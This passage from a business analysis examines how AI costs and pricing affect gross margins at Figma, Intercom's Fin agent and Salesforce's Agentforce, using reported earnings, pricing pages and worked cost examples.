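| **Gross profit** | **224.0** | **314.0** | **+40%** |
| **Gross margin** | **89.7%** | **84.8%** | **−4.9 points** |

Gross profit rose by $90 million. If the margin had stayed at 89.7%, the extra revenue would have added $108 million. The lower margin took away $18 million:

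Change in gross profit = (added revenue × old margin) − (new revenue × fall in margin) = 108 − 18 = $90 million

Each dollar of revenue Figma added came with about 25 cents of added cost, leaving a margin of about 75% on that revenue. Before generative AI, the equivalent cost at Asana, Salesforce and HubSpot was between 7 and 20 cents.

The $18 million is also a rough estimate of how much more AI cost Figma in that quarter than a year earlier, assuming all other delivery costs grew at the same rate as revenue. The estimate rises to about $25 million if the comparison is with the first quarter of 2025, when the margin was 91.5%. Some of this increase may not be due to AI, because Figma was also selling more advisory services and had begun storing customers' data in more countries.

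Figma raised its seat prices in March 2025, and customers moved to the new prices as they renewed over the following year. A price rise adds revenue without adding cost, so it hides part of AI's effect on the gross margin. If the increase accounted for 5% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, the margin without it would have been about 84%.

### The case for accepting a lower margin

When Reuters asked Praveer Melwani, Figma's chief financial officer, in October 2026 about getting gross margin back to the low 90s, he answered "I don't know" and said it was not what he was most focused on. He would accept a lower margin again if it let Figma serve a much larger market. KSL published the Reuters report as *Figma CFO says design platform willing to put margins on the line*.

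Nearly 60% of the Make files created in 2025 came from people who are not designers, such as programmers, product managers and marketers. Figma could sell a new seat for each of them. Including AI in the seat price may therefore bring in revenue beyond credit sales, while a tight limit on AI use could discourage people before they find the features useful. Melwani also thinks Figma needs these features to compete with tools from AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He expects to be able to raise prices later.

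In August he described a repeating cycle in which Figma releases a product for free, which lowers the margin, and later charges for it, which speeds up gross profit growth. Figma Make had completed the cycle by then, while the agent and the other products in beta were starting it.

Figma made $314 million of gross profit on $370 million of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. At its old gross margin of 89.7%, it would have needed $350 million of revenue to earn the same profit. AI therefore covered its extra delivery cost if at least $20 million of that quarter's revenue depended on it, or about 8 of the 48 percentage points of revenue growth. That seems plausible because customers were buying both credits and more seats, but Figma doesn't report how much revenue AI produces. The $20 million also excludes what Figma spent on developing and promoting the features.

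The plan to raise prices later is harder to assess. Figma's customers accepted the new prices of March 2025, and those paying more than $10,000 a year kept renewing at a rate of 97%. But if competition from AI developers is strong enough to justify the spending now, it may also prevent Figma from raising prices later.

### What investors objected to

On 5 August 2026 Figma reported that revenue rose 48% to $370.1 million, and it raised its revenue forecast for the year by $40 million. Its shares fell 16%, according to The Next Web's *Figma grew 48% and raised its outlook*. Figma left its forecast of adjusted operating profit unchanged at $125 million to $135 million, so it planned to spend all of the additional $40 million. The article also reported that operating margin had dropped from 16% to 10% in one quarter and that Figma expected growth to slow to about 36%.

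The drop in operating margin is weak evidence that AI is hurting Figma's finances. Figma attributed the drop partly to its annual conference, which always falls in the second quarter, and gross margin improved in the same quarter. The cash figures are stronger evidence. Figma's operations generated $60.9 million in cash, down from $62.5 million a year earlier, even though revenue had grown by almost half. Melwani said that higher spending on inference was the largest reason for the year-over-year change in free cash flow, the cash left after investment in equipment and software.

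On the August earnings call, an analyst asked whether gross margin had reached its low point now that Figma was charging for credits. Melwani replied that the company was in another period of investment. The main difficulty for investors in the cycle he described is that some AI use will always be free if Figma always has several new products in beta, so its gross margin may keep moving between the low and middle 80s.

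Figma's August forecast was too low. The company had made $88 million of adjusted operating profit in the first half of the year, so the forecast implied at most $47 million for the second half, a margin of about 6%. Figma made about that much in the third quarter alone. Revenue for that quarter grew by 43% rather than the 36% forecast.

Figma's shares fell again after it reported those results on 4 November, and were down about 10% the next afternoon, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Figma Drops 10% After Filing Q3 2026 Results With the SEC* (2026). Jadeja attributes the fall to the lower gross margin and to Figma's forecast of about 33% growth in the fourth quarter. Analysts had expected only 28%, so the forecast should have helped the shares. The general market may explain part of the fall, because the same page showed the S&P 500 index down 3.9%. By late November, Figma's shares had lost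 54% of their value since the start of the year. Investors had also worried that AI models would replace Figma's product, so it is impossible to tell from the share price how much of the loss came from the margin.

### More credits at the same price

Figma announced with its third-quarter results that customers would get more credits at the same price. Melwani said this might reduce revenue in the near term, according to EconoTimes' *Figma Expands AI Credits at Current Prices as Shares Fall 7%* (2026).

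Suppose a team has an allowance of 10,000 credits a month, uses 15,000 and buys the other 5,000. If Figma raises the allowance to 15,000, the team pays nothing extra but costs just as much to serve, so gross profit falls by the full amount of the lost revenue. If the larger allowance also leads the team to use more credits, Figma's costs rise as well. The change can pay for itself only if it leads customers to buy more seats, stay longer or eventually exceed the larger allowance.

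Gross margin had already fallen to 82% in the third quarter. Revenue grew by $21 million from the previous quarter, but added costs offset about two-thirds of that increase. Melwani had warned in August that the free products would make the margin vary, and their growing use is the most likely cause of the decline.

Figma hopes to offset such costs with its own design-trained model, which handles some of the agent's requests. Chief executive Dylan Field said this work could include further training of open-source models. The in-house model's share of the work doubled in the third quarter. EconoTimes also reported that users undid a smaller share of the AI's output, a sign that quality had not fallen overall.

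The saving depends on the share Figma started from, which it hasn't published. Suppose a request to the in-house model costs 30% as much as one to an outside model:

| In-house share of the work | Average cost per request, compared with using only outside models | Saving from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| From 5% to 10% | From 96.5% to 93% | 4% |
| From 30% to 60% | From 79% to 58% | 27% |

Judging by Figma's accounts, the saving was small or heavier use offset it. At customers paying more than $10,000 a year, the number of people using credits each week grew by almost 50% during the quarter. If AI cost Figma $18 million to $25 million in the second quarter, as estimated above, 50% more users at the same cost each would have added $9 million to $12 million. Other delivery costs, growing with revenue, would have added about $2 million, for a total of $11 million to $14 million. The actual increase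 was about $14 million, so Figma was probably spending as much on each AI user as before, even with the in-house model doing more of the work.

### What credit sales and retention show so far

Figma has not said how much revenue credits bring in, but the growth in its total revenue gives a clue. Revenue rose by about $30 million in each of the two quarters before limits took full effect, by $37 million in the second quarter of 2026, and by $21 million in the third. The extra $7 million in the second quarter could be the first large wave of credit sales, which would make them about 2% of revenue, but it could equally have come from seats. The smaller increase in the third quarter suggests that the source of the extra revenue did not keep growing at the same pace.

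The customers Figma describes have bought more credits over time. One technology company quintupled its commitment within a quarter, and a payments company raised its commitment nearly eightfold in five months. Companies pick their best examples for investors, though, and a large multiple of a small first order can still be a small amount.

Figma's broader figures measure use more than sales. Figma reported that over 80% of customers paying more than $10,000 a year were using credits weekly in the second quarter, but it based that figure on the quarter's busiest week and included customers that never exceeded their allowance. Figma said in May that small teams that bought add-ons were spending over three times as much per year as other teams. Those teams also had more seats, so much of the difference probably existed before they bought any credits.

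Among users in Figma's larger organisations who had been over their allowance before 18 March, over 75% were still using credits at the end of April and over 95% were still active on Figma. The limits drove very few people away from the product, but up to a quarter of these heaviest AI users had stopped using credits. Those who continued may have bought more credits or kept within their allowance, and either would help the margin.

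Retention has also held up. Figma's net dollar retention rate compares what customers pay now with what the same customers paid a year earlier, after subtracting those who left or cut back. It covers customers that were paying more than $10,000 a year at the start:

| End of | Net dollar retention |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | 131% |
| December 2025 | 136% |
| March 2026 | 139% |
| June 2026 | 136% |

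A rate of 136% means that these customers were paying 36% more in total. The increase includes added seats and the March 2025 price increase as well as credits, and most of it predates the limits. Figma sells several types of seat, including developer seats and "full" seats. As of the end of June 2026, about two-thirds of these customers had added full seats since their previous renewal. Figma said this was consistent with earlier quarters, so the limits did not obviously stop customers from adding seats.

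But few customers had had a chance to leave over the limits. Figma took a full year to move all customers to its March 2025 prices because they switched at renewal. On the same timetable, only about a quarter would have renewed between the start of enforcement and the end of June 2026, and the last will renew in March 2027.

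## Intercom Fin: charging for each resolved conversation

Intercom, which sells customer-support software, charges for its AI agent, Fin, only when the agent appears to have solved a customer's problem, whereas Figma's credits pay for AI use regardless of the outcome. Fin answers questions by chat, email and phone, using the help articles of the business that uses it. Gupta dates its launch to 14 March 2023, at $0.99 per resolution, which is still the price. Intercom renamed itself Fin in May 2026.

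### What counts as a resolution

Intercom's help page on billing, *Fin AI Agent outcomes* by Sher, defines two kinds of resolution. In a confirmed resolution, the person asking says the answer helped. In an assumed resolution, the person leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. Intercom's software applies these rules to what the person did, so the vendor decides whether it gets paid.

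| What happens | Charge to the business |
|---|---|
| The person confirms the answer, or leaves without asking for more help | $0.99 |
| Fin completes a procedure that the business designed to end with a handoff to an employee | $0.99 |
| The person asks for a human, or Fin detects frustration and hands over | None |
| A procedure fails | None |
| Fin asks a clarifying question and gets no reply | None |
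| The person returns to the same conversation for more help | Intercom cancels the earlier charge |

Intercom charges at most once per conversation, however many questions Fin answers. It added the handoff charge later. An older help page described a charge only for resolutions.

Businesses can also use Fin with another company's support software. According to Fin's pricing page for those customers, 24 hours without a reply to an answer counts as an assumed resolution. These businesses pay at least $49 a month, which covers 50 resolutions, and lose any they don't use. A business where Fin resolves five conversations a month therefore pays $9.80 for each.

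### A $0.99 price for a $1.21 result

In *The Customer Service Revolution*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Intercom's chief executive Eoghan McCabe said he had been told to expect a cost of $1.21 per resolution. He chose to charge $0.99 because he liked the look of the number and wanted an aggressive price, so Intercom "took a hit on each resolution at the start". In Chargebee's *How Fin is rebuilding FP&A for outcome-based AI*, Tommy Bettles, who heads Intercom's financial planning, also said that Fin had a negative margin at launch.

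The cost of a resolution is higher than the cost of a conversation because Intercom pays for the failures too. Aisling O'Reilly, its head of pricing, told Chargebee that costs rise with the number of conversations Fin takes part in, not the number it resolves. So:

Cost per paid result = cost per attempt ÷ resolution rate

Fin resolved about 35% of conversations at launch, according to Intercom's chief AI officer, Fergal Reid, whom Rike and Buchanan (2026) cite in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*. If the $1.21 forecast assumed that rate, each conversation cost about 42 cents. By 2025, the rate was about 65%. The table shows how much difference that makes if the cost per conversation stays the same:

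| Per 10,000 conversations | 35% resolved | 65% resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of all attempts | $4,235 | $4,235 |
| Paid resolutions | 3,500 | 6,500 |
| Revenue | $3,465 | $6,435 |
| **Gross profit** | **−$770** | **$2,200** |
| **Gross margin** | **−22%** | **34%** |
| Cost per paid resolution | $1.21 | $0.65 |

Fin would break even at a resolution rate of about 43%. Above that, each percentage point adds $99 of revenue at no extra cost, much as an extra seat did for older software. If raising the rate requires more computing, it still increases profit as long as each point adds less than a cent to the cost of a conversation.

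Gross margin can understate the damage from a lower resolution rate. In an example from Rike and Buchanan, each conversation costs the vendor 10 cents and the resolution rate falls from 40% to 25%. Gross margin falls from 75% to 60%, which many software firms could tolerate, but gross profit falls by half because the vendor has fewer resolved conversations to bill.

### How Fin became profitable

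McCabe said on the podcast that Fin had since reached "software-level gross margins". A few months earlier, he had called its margins "very, very healthy", according to TBPN Digest's *Eoghan McCabe on Intercom's AI agent Fin* (2025). Intercom has never published Fin's margin or its cost per resolution, as Rike and Buchanan point out, so outsiders can't check either statement.

The improvement in the resolution rate is better documented, though all the figures come from the company and include assumed resolutions. The GTMnow Newsletter puts the rate at 27% at launch, lower than Reid's figure, and 67% in early 2026. SentiSense's *Salesforce Acquires AI Customer Service Platform Fin for $3.6 Billion* (2026) gives roughly 76% in June. Reid attributed only a few points of the increase up to 2025 to better models, and most of it to finding the right help article more often and to better instructions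 and workflows.

Businesses can also raise their resolution rate by giving Fin easier work. One customer wrote in Intercom Community's *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* that they had stopped sending it people who only asked things it couldn't handle. This saves Intercom the cost of attempts that were likely to fail, but it makes the product look better than it is.

Rike and Buchanan attribute most of the margin gain to the higher resolution rate. That is doubtful if "software-level" means about 80%, Sacra's estimate of Intercom's gross margin before AI. Raising the resolution rate from 35% to 65%, as in the table, produces a margin of only 34%, and even raising it from 27% to 67% would produce only 51%. To reach 80% at the 65% rate, Intercom would also have had to cut the cost of each conversation by 70%, from 42 cents to about 13.

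Falling model prices helped with that, but Reid said Fin was also doing much more work in each conversation, answering harder questions, reading more text and running extra checks. Intercom also matched models to tasks. Bettles said a simple problem doesn't need a top-end model, and product managers can now see what each feature costs to run.

*How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen* (Bronsdon, 2026) reports that Intercom had been spending $250,000 a month on OpenAI's GPT to summarise text. It saved nearly all of that money by switching to a small open model that it had trained further for the task. The saving would add about three percentage points to the gross margin of a product with $100 million in yearly revenue, and more if revenue were lower.

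Intercom later built Apex, a customer support model. Salesforce (2026), which has agreed to buy Intercom, says Apex resolves more conversations than the best general models on the market. Apex probably did not affect the margins McCabe described in 2025, when Reid mentioned custom models only for particular steps, such as ranking search results.

Competition could reduce the gain. Rike and Buchanan report that in April 2026 HubSpot changed the price of its support agent from $1.00 per conversation to $0.50 per resolved conversation. At a 65% resolution rate, this cuts the average price per conversation by about two-thirds. If Fin has an 80% gross margin and Intercom matched HubSpot's price, the margin would fall to about 60%, and gross profit per resolution would fall from 79 cents to 30 cents.

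Like a flat fee, a single price per resolution does not rise with the cost of the work, and hard questions cost more to answer than easy ones. McCabe expects to eventually charge more for resolutions that save an employee an hour or more, and mentioned prices of up to $4.99. The research firm Gartner, cited by Rike and Buchanan, predicts that the AI cost of a resolution will exceed $3 by 2030. If Fin's costs rose that high, its $0.99 price would cover less than a third of them.

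### Revenue and lost seats

Fin's annual recurring revenue grew from $1 million to over $100 million, according to The GTMnow Podcast's *How Intercom Built the Highest-Performing AI Agent on the Market* (2026). A month later, TBPN Digest's *Intercom raises $250M in debt to fund its AI customer agent Fin* (2026) described that revenue as still approaching $100 million, from 8,000 customers. That averages about $12,500 a year per customer, or roughly 1,050 resolutions a month.

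The podcast also says Fin resolves a million issues a week. At $0.99 each, those would bring in only about $51 million a year. Prepaid commitments and phone support, which Intercom prices separately, could explain some of the difference, or the two figures may come from different dates.

Intercom still charges support teams by the seat, so an AI agent that does their work could reduce its seat revenue. Sacra's *From Seats to Per-Resolution Pricing* quotes the founders acknowledging that they might have to "cannibalize a little bit of our seat business".

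Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on Fin's margin. Suppose a support worker uses a $100 seat, on which Intercom makes $80 of gross profit, and costs the employer $6,500 a month in total. McCabe estimated that a resolution by Intercom's own staff costs $26, including salaries and offices, and at that rate the worker resolves 250 conversations a month. If Fin takes over all of them and the business cancels the seat, Intercom's monthly gross profit changes as follows:

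| Fin's cost per resolution | Gross profit on 250 resolutions | Change after losing the seat |
|---|---|---|
| $1.21 | −$55 | −$135 |
| $0.65 | $85 | +$5 |
| $0.20 | $198 | +$118 |

Revenue from this customer rises from $100 to $247.50 in every case. At the launch cost, Intercom would have replaced a profitable seat with resolved conversations that brought in more revenue but lost money.

Intercom hasn't said how many seats it has lost to Fin. The podcast's host reports that most support teams had more work than they could handle, so Fin generally affected hiring plans rather than causing layoffs. Sacra estimates that Intercom's total revenue grew by 10% in 2023, when customers were shrinking support teams and cutting software budgets, and by 25% in 2024, to $343 million. Any seat losses were therefore too small to stop revenue growth from speeding up, but Fin's resolution rate has risen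 since then.

### Why the method suits customer support

In September 2026, Gupta found outcome-based prices only in customer service. He suggests this is because both sides can observe a resolved conversation, attribute it to the AI and write it into a contract. The evidence is thin, because it consists of one AI-native company, Sierra, and three products that Gupta selected for their unusual pricing.

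Support also suits this pricing because conversations are short and numerous, and a business can compare the price with what it pays its staff. Some companies told McCabe that a human resolution costs them as little as $5. He thinks that figure is too low, but even then Fin's price is 80% lower. A coding agent's work is harder to price this way, because a fix can pass its tests and cause a fault months later, after several people have changed the same code.

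More recent offers partly fit this pattern. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that OpenAI has begun charging some large customers only when its AI completes a task, and the example is again customer support. *The AI monetization debate shifts again* (Poyar, 2026) reports that Cognition, which makes a coding agent, has promised to fund up to $10 million of a customer's usage until it delivers real engineering value. Intercom has also moved into sales, where it charges $9.99 when Fin finds that a prospect meets criteria the business has set. It doesn't charge for a completed sale, which depends on many things Fin can't control.

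Scott Woody, who runs the billing company Metronome, thinks outcome-based pricing is mostly a myth. In Poyar's summary, he argues that only companies with very large contracts or near-monopoly power can measure outcomes well enough to charge for them. He regards a resolved support conversation as an output, a countable unit of work. Bain's *AI Pricing* distinguishes outputs from outcomes by who bears the risk of poor quality. By that test, Fin falls between the two. Intercom bears the risk that a person rejects an answer, but the business using Fin bears the risk that a person accepts a wrong one or gives up.

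### When silence counts as success

According to Intercom's help page, the business pays even if a frustrated person leaves after an answer without asking for more help. A vendor that is paid for such conversations has less reason to find out whether the answer helped. Some customers have objected. One wrote on Intercom's forum that "assumed resolution" was a misnomer because employees were still correcting wrong answers. The same customer reported a confirmed resolution rate of close to 30%.

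The rules can confuse even Intercom's own staff, who told customers at an event that they wouldn't pay if an employee replied after Fin. The company corrected this in Intercom Community's *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, explaining that customers would pay unless the person contacting them had asked for more help. Intercom still charges if the person asks for a human but goes silent when Fin first requests some details, provided the business has turned on the setting that collects them.

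Suppose that in the earlier example of 6,500 paid resolutions, people confirmed 3,000, and 700 of the other 3,500 were actually failures. The business would pay $1.11 for each problem solved. For Intercom, the 700 failures would provide 11% of revenue but, at the 34% margin, 32% of gross profit, because it pays for the attempts whether or not it can bill for them. Even a slightly generous definition of a resolution can therefore greatly improve a vendor's results.

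Intercom has a reasonable case for counting silence as a resolution, since many people who get a good answer leave without replying. If it billed only the 3,000 confirmed resolutions, it would have to charge about $2.15 for each to earn the same revenue. It also cancels the charge if the person returns to the same conversation, but not if they phone instead or stop buying from the business. Businesses can read every conversation they paid for, so they could check a random sample of the assumed resolutions and estimate how many were failures.

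Zendesk, a rival, has a stricter test. It waits 72 hours and then has an AI model check whether the answer was relevant, according to its *About automated resolutions for AI agents*. This should catch some failures that Fin's rule would miss, but Zendesk still controls the check and has to pay for it.

Charging for every conversation avoids the argument over what counts as a success, but the business also pays for failures. McCabe said this would leave Intercom with no financial reason to improve Fin, and that the customers Intercom surveyed didn't want to be charged this way. Rike and Buchanan report that Decagon, another maker of support agents, says the vast majority of its customers choose to pay per conversation. Both companies have an interest in defending their pricing, and customers who preferred the other method may already have gone elsewhere. Salesforce, which agreed in June 2026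 to buy Intercom for about $3.6 billion, also began by charging per conversation for its agent, Agentforce.

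## Salesforce Agentforce: from conversations to credits and licences

Salesforce had a large per-seat business to protect when it began selling AI agents. Its subscriptions brought in $10.8 billion in the quarter to July 2026, about 30 times Figma's revenue. Agentforce is its platform for building agents that can answer customers' questions, qualify sales leads and update records. Since 2024 Salesforce has charged for it per conversation, per action, per user and per company.

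### How the price changed

Salesforce made Agentforce generally available on 29 October 2024 (Salesforce, 2024). Its agents can start work when a record changes, without anyone asking, so per-user pricing was a poor fit. Salesforce instead charged per conversation, starting at $2 with volume discounts, according to CX Today's *Salesforce Goes Live with Agentforce*. Customers on Enterprise Edition or above could try 1,000 conversations free.

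The price looked high. Constellation Research's *Salesforce debuts Agentforce* (2024) asked in its headline whether companies would pay it. Fin already charged less than half as much, and only for conversations it resolved. Gupta classifies Agentforce's conversation price as outcome-based, but the second person who categorised the sample disagreed, and Gupta now treats it as a borderline case. The price is closer to usage-based, because customers pay the same for a conversation whether or not the agent solves the problem.

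On 15 May 2025, Salesforce (2025) introduced Flex Credits at $500 per 100,000. An action, such as updating a customer record, uses 20 credits and so costs 10 cents. A hard action costs the same as an easy one, so a difficult job costs more only if it takes more actions. Salesforce therefore made only a loose comparison when it likened the change to paying a lawyer $300 an hour and a neighbour's teenager $30 an hour to mow the lawn.

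The same announcement promised per-user licences with unmetered use of agents that help employees. Salesforce did not announce prices until the licences went on sale that summer. By December it also offered a company-wide licence, the Agentic Enterprise License Agreement, which Futurum Group's *Salesforce Q3 FY 2026* covers.

| Date | What the customer pays for | Price |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A conversation | From $2, less volume discounts |
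| May 2025 | An action | $0.10, paid in credits |
| Summer 2025 | A user, with unmetered employee-facing agents | Monthly fee, not set in the May announcement |
| By December 2025 | The whole company | Fee set by contract |

Salesforce kept changing its pricing after it introduced licences. In June 2026, chief executive Marc Benioff was moving the company towards usage-based pricing, according to an article republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Around late August, The Information published *How Salesforce Is Overhauling the Way It Charges for AI*. PULSE (2026), a news aggregator, listed it beside a headline about Salesforce's outcome-based pricing and another about contracts that combine subscription fees with usage charges. The headlines suggest that Salesforce was adding outcome-based pricing while keeping subscriptions and usage charges, but they include no rates.

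Salesforce also gained outcome-based pricing when it completed its purchase of Fin in the quarter to October 2026, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*.

### One customer under four prices

Suppose a retailer's support department handles 20,000 conversations a month, the agent takes three actions in each, and each action costs Salesforce 5 cents in computing. The retailer could pay by the conversation or by the action. It could instead buy licences for its 60 support staff, who would consult the agent as they answer, at an assumed $125 a month each, or a company-wide licence at an assumed $9,000 a month.

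| | Ordinary month | Twice as many conversations | Twice as many actions per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill at $2 a conversation | $40,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| Bill at $0.10 an action | $6,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Bill for 60 user licences | $7,500 | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| Bill for a company-wide licence | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| **Salesforce's computing cost** | **$3,000** | **$6,000** | **$6,000** |

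With a price per conversation, the retailer pays more when more people write in, but Salesforce covers the added cost when their problems take longer to solve. With credits, the retailer pays more in both cases. Under either licence, Salesforce pays for all the extra use. Its gross profit on the 60 user licences falls from $4,500 to $1,500 when use doubles, and it loses money on them once the agent takes more than 150,000 actions a month, 2.5 times the ordinary number. Salesforce would start to lose money on the company-wide licence at three times the ordinary number.

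Credits also cut the price of simple support work steeply. A conversation with fewer than 20 actions costs less under credits. This retailer's bill falls by 85%, and Salesforce's gross profit falls from $37,000 to $3,000. The real drop was probably smaller, because a customer of this size would have negotiated a discount on the $2 conversation price. To make up the difference, Salesforce would still have needed customers to give agents much more work.

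### Why licences came back

A support manager can't control how many people write in or easily predict how many actions an agent will take to answer them, so a metered bill varies while the department's budget is usually fixed for the year. When Salesforce announced the licences, it cited a survey in which 90% of chief information officers said that managing AI costs limited the value they could get from AI. An analyst at 451 Research added that most businesses still preferred to buy technology by licence, although interest in prices tied to outcomes was growing.

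Salesforce published both findings to support products it was launching, so they may overstate the demand. But they fit buyers' wider preference for fixed bills. Salesforce promised that companies could use the licences "without the concern of running into usage caps".

TechRadar's *Salesforce says per-user pricing will be new AI norm* reports that the company was comfortable charging per seat again because its customers weren't cutting many workers. The article also warns that some employees barely use the tools, which makes their seats poor value for customers. Those seats are the most profitable for the vendor, as with Microsoft's Copilot.

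Salesforce limited its risk by offering the unmetered licences only for agents that employees use. In May 2025 it continued to charge by usage for agents on public websites, whose use isn't limited by employees' working hours. A company-wide licence that also covered public-facing agents for a fixed fee would remove that protection.

Salesforce also let customers exchange user licences for credits, or credits for licences, under a Flex Agreement. A business that needs fewer support staff can move the money to AI agents instead of cancelling licences. Suppose a customer exchanges $10,000 a month of ordinary seats, which have an 80% gross margin, for credits. Salesforce's revenue stays the same, but if the customer uses every credit, at the 5-cent cost assumed above, the delivery cost rises from $2,000 to $5,000 and gross profit falls from $8,000 to $5,000.

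### Revenue and customers

Salesforce reports annual recurring revenue for Agentforce, and a combined figure that adds Data 360, which brings together a customer's data from different systems:

| Results published | Agentforce | Agentforce and Data 360 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | About $540 million | Nearly $1.4 billion |
| August 2026 | Over $1.5 billion | Nearly $3.9 billion |

The earlier figures come from MarketBeat's *Salesforce Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) and Constellation Research's *Salesforce delivers strong Q3 as Agentforce, Data 360 surge* (2025), and the later ones from Salesforce (2026).

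Some of the near-tripling in Agentforce's reported revenue over nine months may come from a change in what Salesforce counts. In the second quarter of its 2027 financial year, the company widened its definition of Agentforce revenue to include Slackbot (an assistant in its workplace chat program, Slack) and a product called Headless 360. It didn't say how much they added.

By December 2025, Salesforce had signed 18,500 Agentforce deals, of which 9,500 were paid. The paid deals averaged about $57,000 a year, which would buy 570,000 actions at the list price. The other 9,000 had brought in no revenue yet, though any agents running under them still used computing power. A customer can sign more than one deal, so the number of paying companies was probably below 9,500.

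The August highlights included no new deal count, but they showed demand for licences, as bookings of two premium packages with agent features more than doubled in a quarter. Salesforce then stopped reporting a separate figure for Agentforce in its results of 2 December 2026, as Jadeja (2026) points out in *Salesforce Just Stopped Reporting Agentforce Revenue*. Total revenue for that quarter grew by 13% to $11.63 billion, and Benioff told analysts that seats were "durable".

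### What happened to the subscription margin

The accounts Salesforce published in August 2026 allow a comparison of two quarters with the same quarters a year earlier. The last column excludes amortisation, the share of the price of acquired technology that Salesforce charges to each quarter. The calculation treats all amortisation in cost of revenue as a subscription cost.

| Quarter to | Subscription revenue, $ million | Cost of that revenue, $ million | Gross margin | Gross margin without amortisation |
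|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 9,297 | 1,611 | 82.7% | 84.4% |
| July 2025 | 9,690 | 1,645 | 83.0% | 84.6% |
| April 2026 | 10,593 | 1,953 | 81.6% | 83.9% |
| July 2026 | 10,820 | 2,021 | 81.3% | 83.5% |

Gross margin fell by 1.7 percentage points in the year to July 2026, to about 81%, its level in July 2021, before generative AI. Gross profit rose by 9%, to $8.8 billion. About 0.6 points of the fall in margin came from amortisation, which rose from $150 million to $234 million after Salesforce bought Informatica, a data-management company, in late 2025.

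The remaining 1.1 points are worth about $118 million a quarter. Informatica is unlikely to account for the whole drop. It contributed $440 million of subscription revenue, so its gross margin before amortisation would have to be only 58%, which would be low for established software.

New revenue has also become more expensive to deliver. Each dollar of subscription revenue that Salesforce added over the year came with 33 cents of added cost, up from 12 cents in 2021. Without amortisation, the added cost was 26 cents, close to Figma's 25 cents.

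### Too small to move the total

Agentforce's $1.5 billion a year is about $375 million a quarter, or 3.5% of subscription revenue. At that size, even a very unprofitable product would do limited damage. If everything else kept the 84.6% margin of July 2025, the effect would be:

| Agentforce's gross margin | Fall in the total subscription margin |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2 points |
| 50% | 1.2 points |
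| 0% | 2.9 points |

If Agentforce caused all of the actual 1.1-point fall, its margin would be about 53%. That is probably too low, because other costs may also have grown faster than revenue, including those from Informatica and from AI features that Salesforce doesn't count as Agentforce. Agentforce's small share of revenue limits its effect on the total margin for now, but if 53% were right and Agentforce grew to 15% of subscription revenue, the total margin without amortisation would fall to about 80%.

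### Whether the price covers the computing

Salesforce's token counts suggest that its AI prices comfortably covered the cost of the models, at least at first. Agentforce had processed more than 3.2 trillion tokens by December 2025, according to Salesforce (2025). That many tokens would cost $6.4 million at $2 per million, the late-2026 input price of the mid-priced models described earlier, or $32 million if all of them were output tokens at $10 per million. In late 2025, Agentforce was bringing in about $135 million a quarter.

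Use grew quickly after that. The article on MEXC reports that Salesforce as a whole processed 28.6 trillion tokens in the quarter to April 2026. At $2 per million tokens, that would cost $57 million, or 0.5% of subscription revenue. Excluding amortisation, delivery costs that quarter were $58 million higher than they would have been at the previous year's margin. The near match is partly luck, because output tokens cost more than $2 per million, cached input tokens cost much less, and Salesforce's own rates aren't public. Model use could still plausibly explain a cost of this size.

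In the next quarter that extra cost roughly doubled, to the $118 million above. Salesforce's agents completed 3.2 billion tasks, up 97%. Two quarters are too few to prove that one caused the other, but the figures are consistent with AI use driving the increase in cost.

Individual actions may be less profitable than the totals suggest. If a request costs the 2.5 cents estimated earlier, a 10-cent action has a 75% margin before other costs when it needs one request, but loses money when it needs five. Benioff said in December 2025 that Salesforce uses all the large language models, so it can reduce that risk by choosing cheaper ones.

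Salesforce has been optimistic. Briefly's *Salesforce finds new AI monetization knobs to twist* quotes the company on a "very high margin opportunity" and on earning three or four times as much from each customer. Those margins would last only if customers on unmetered licences kept their use moderate.

### Costs and gains in other lines

Salesforce could also protect its gross margin by cutting other parts of its cost of revenue. If its own AI agents answer more customer questions, it needs fewer support staff, and the savings would offset part of the computing bill. The accounts combine these savings with the computing costs, so AI may cost more than the net increase of $118 million.

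Salesforce shows little sign of having moved large AI costs into operating expenses. Research and development rose from 14.5% to 14.9% of total revenue in the year to July 2026, and sales and marketing from 33.6% to 34.0%, partly because of amortisation. But research spending grew by $206 million, enough to hide tens of millions of dollars of computing. According to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026), Salesforce's operating margin rose to 22.8% in the following quarter, from 21.3% a year earlier, but that doesn't show whether gross margin recovered.

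Salesforce has made a large gain from AI that doesn't count towards its gross margin. It owns a stake in Anthropic, whose models it combines with customers' records in a product called Claudeforce, according to Webull's page on the August earnings call. Constellation Research's *Salesforce Q2 shines amid AI demand* (2026) reports that Salesforce recorded an investment gain of $2.61 billion in the quarter to July 2026, largely from that stake. The gain exceeded the cost of delivering its subscriptions that quarter. Salesforce can't count on repeating it, but the stake partly hedges its costs. If Anthropic raised its prices, Salesforce's gross margin would fall, but its shares in Anthropic might gain value.

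## Gross margins across software companies: accounts and surveys

Salesforce's subscription margin fell by less than two percentage points in a year, while Figma's margin fell by more than nine points in 18 months. Survey results vary even more. Several surveys put the gross margin on AI products at roughly 50%, and one finds that the typical software company still has a gross margin above 80%. Most of these figures are compatible because they cover different companies and often measure one product rather than a whole business.

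### Six listed companies

Three other listed companies have linked changes in their gross margin to AI. Doximity runs an online network for US doctors, Wix sells tools for building websites, and Duolingo teaches languages through an app. The table lists them alongside the three companies whose accounts are examined in earlier sections.

| Company and period | Gross margin | Change, points | Main explanation |
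|---|---|---|---|
| Figma, Q1 2025 to Q3 2026, adjusted | 91.5% to 82% | −9.5 | Heavier AI use and more capable models |
| Doximity, June quarter 2025 to June quarter 2026 | 89.2% to 84.9% | −4.3 | Spending on AI |
| Salesforce subscriptions, July quarter 2025 to July quarter 2026 | 83.0% to 81.3% | −1.7 | Partly amortisation of acquired technology |
| Wix, Q4 2024 to full-year 2025 forecast, adjusted | 70% to 68–69% | −1 to −2 | AI costs at Base44, a product it had bought |
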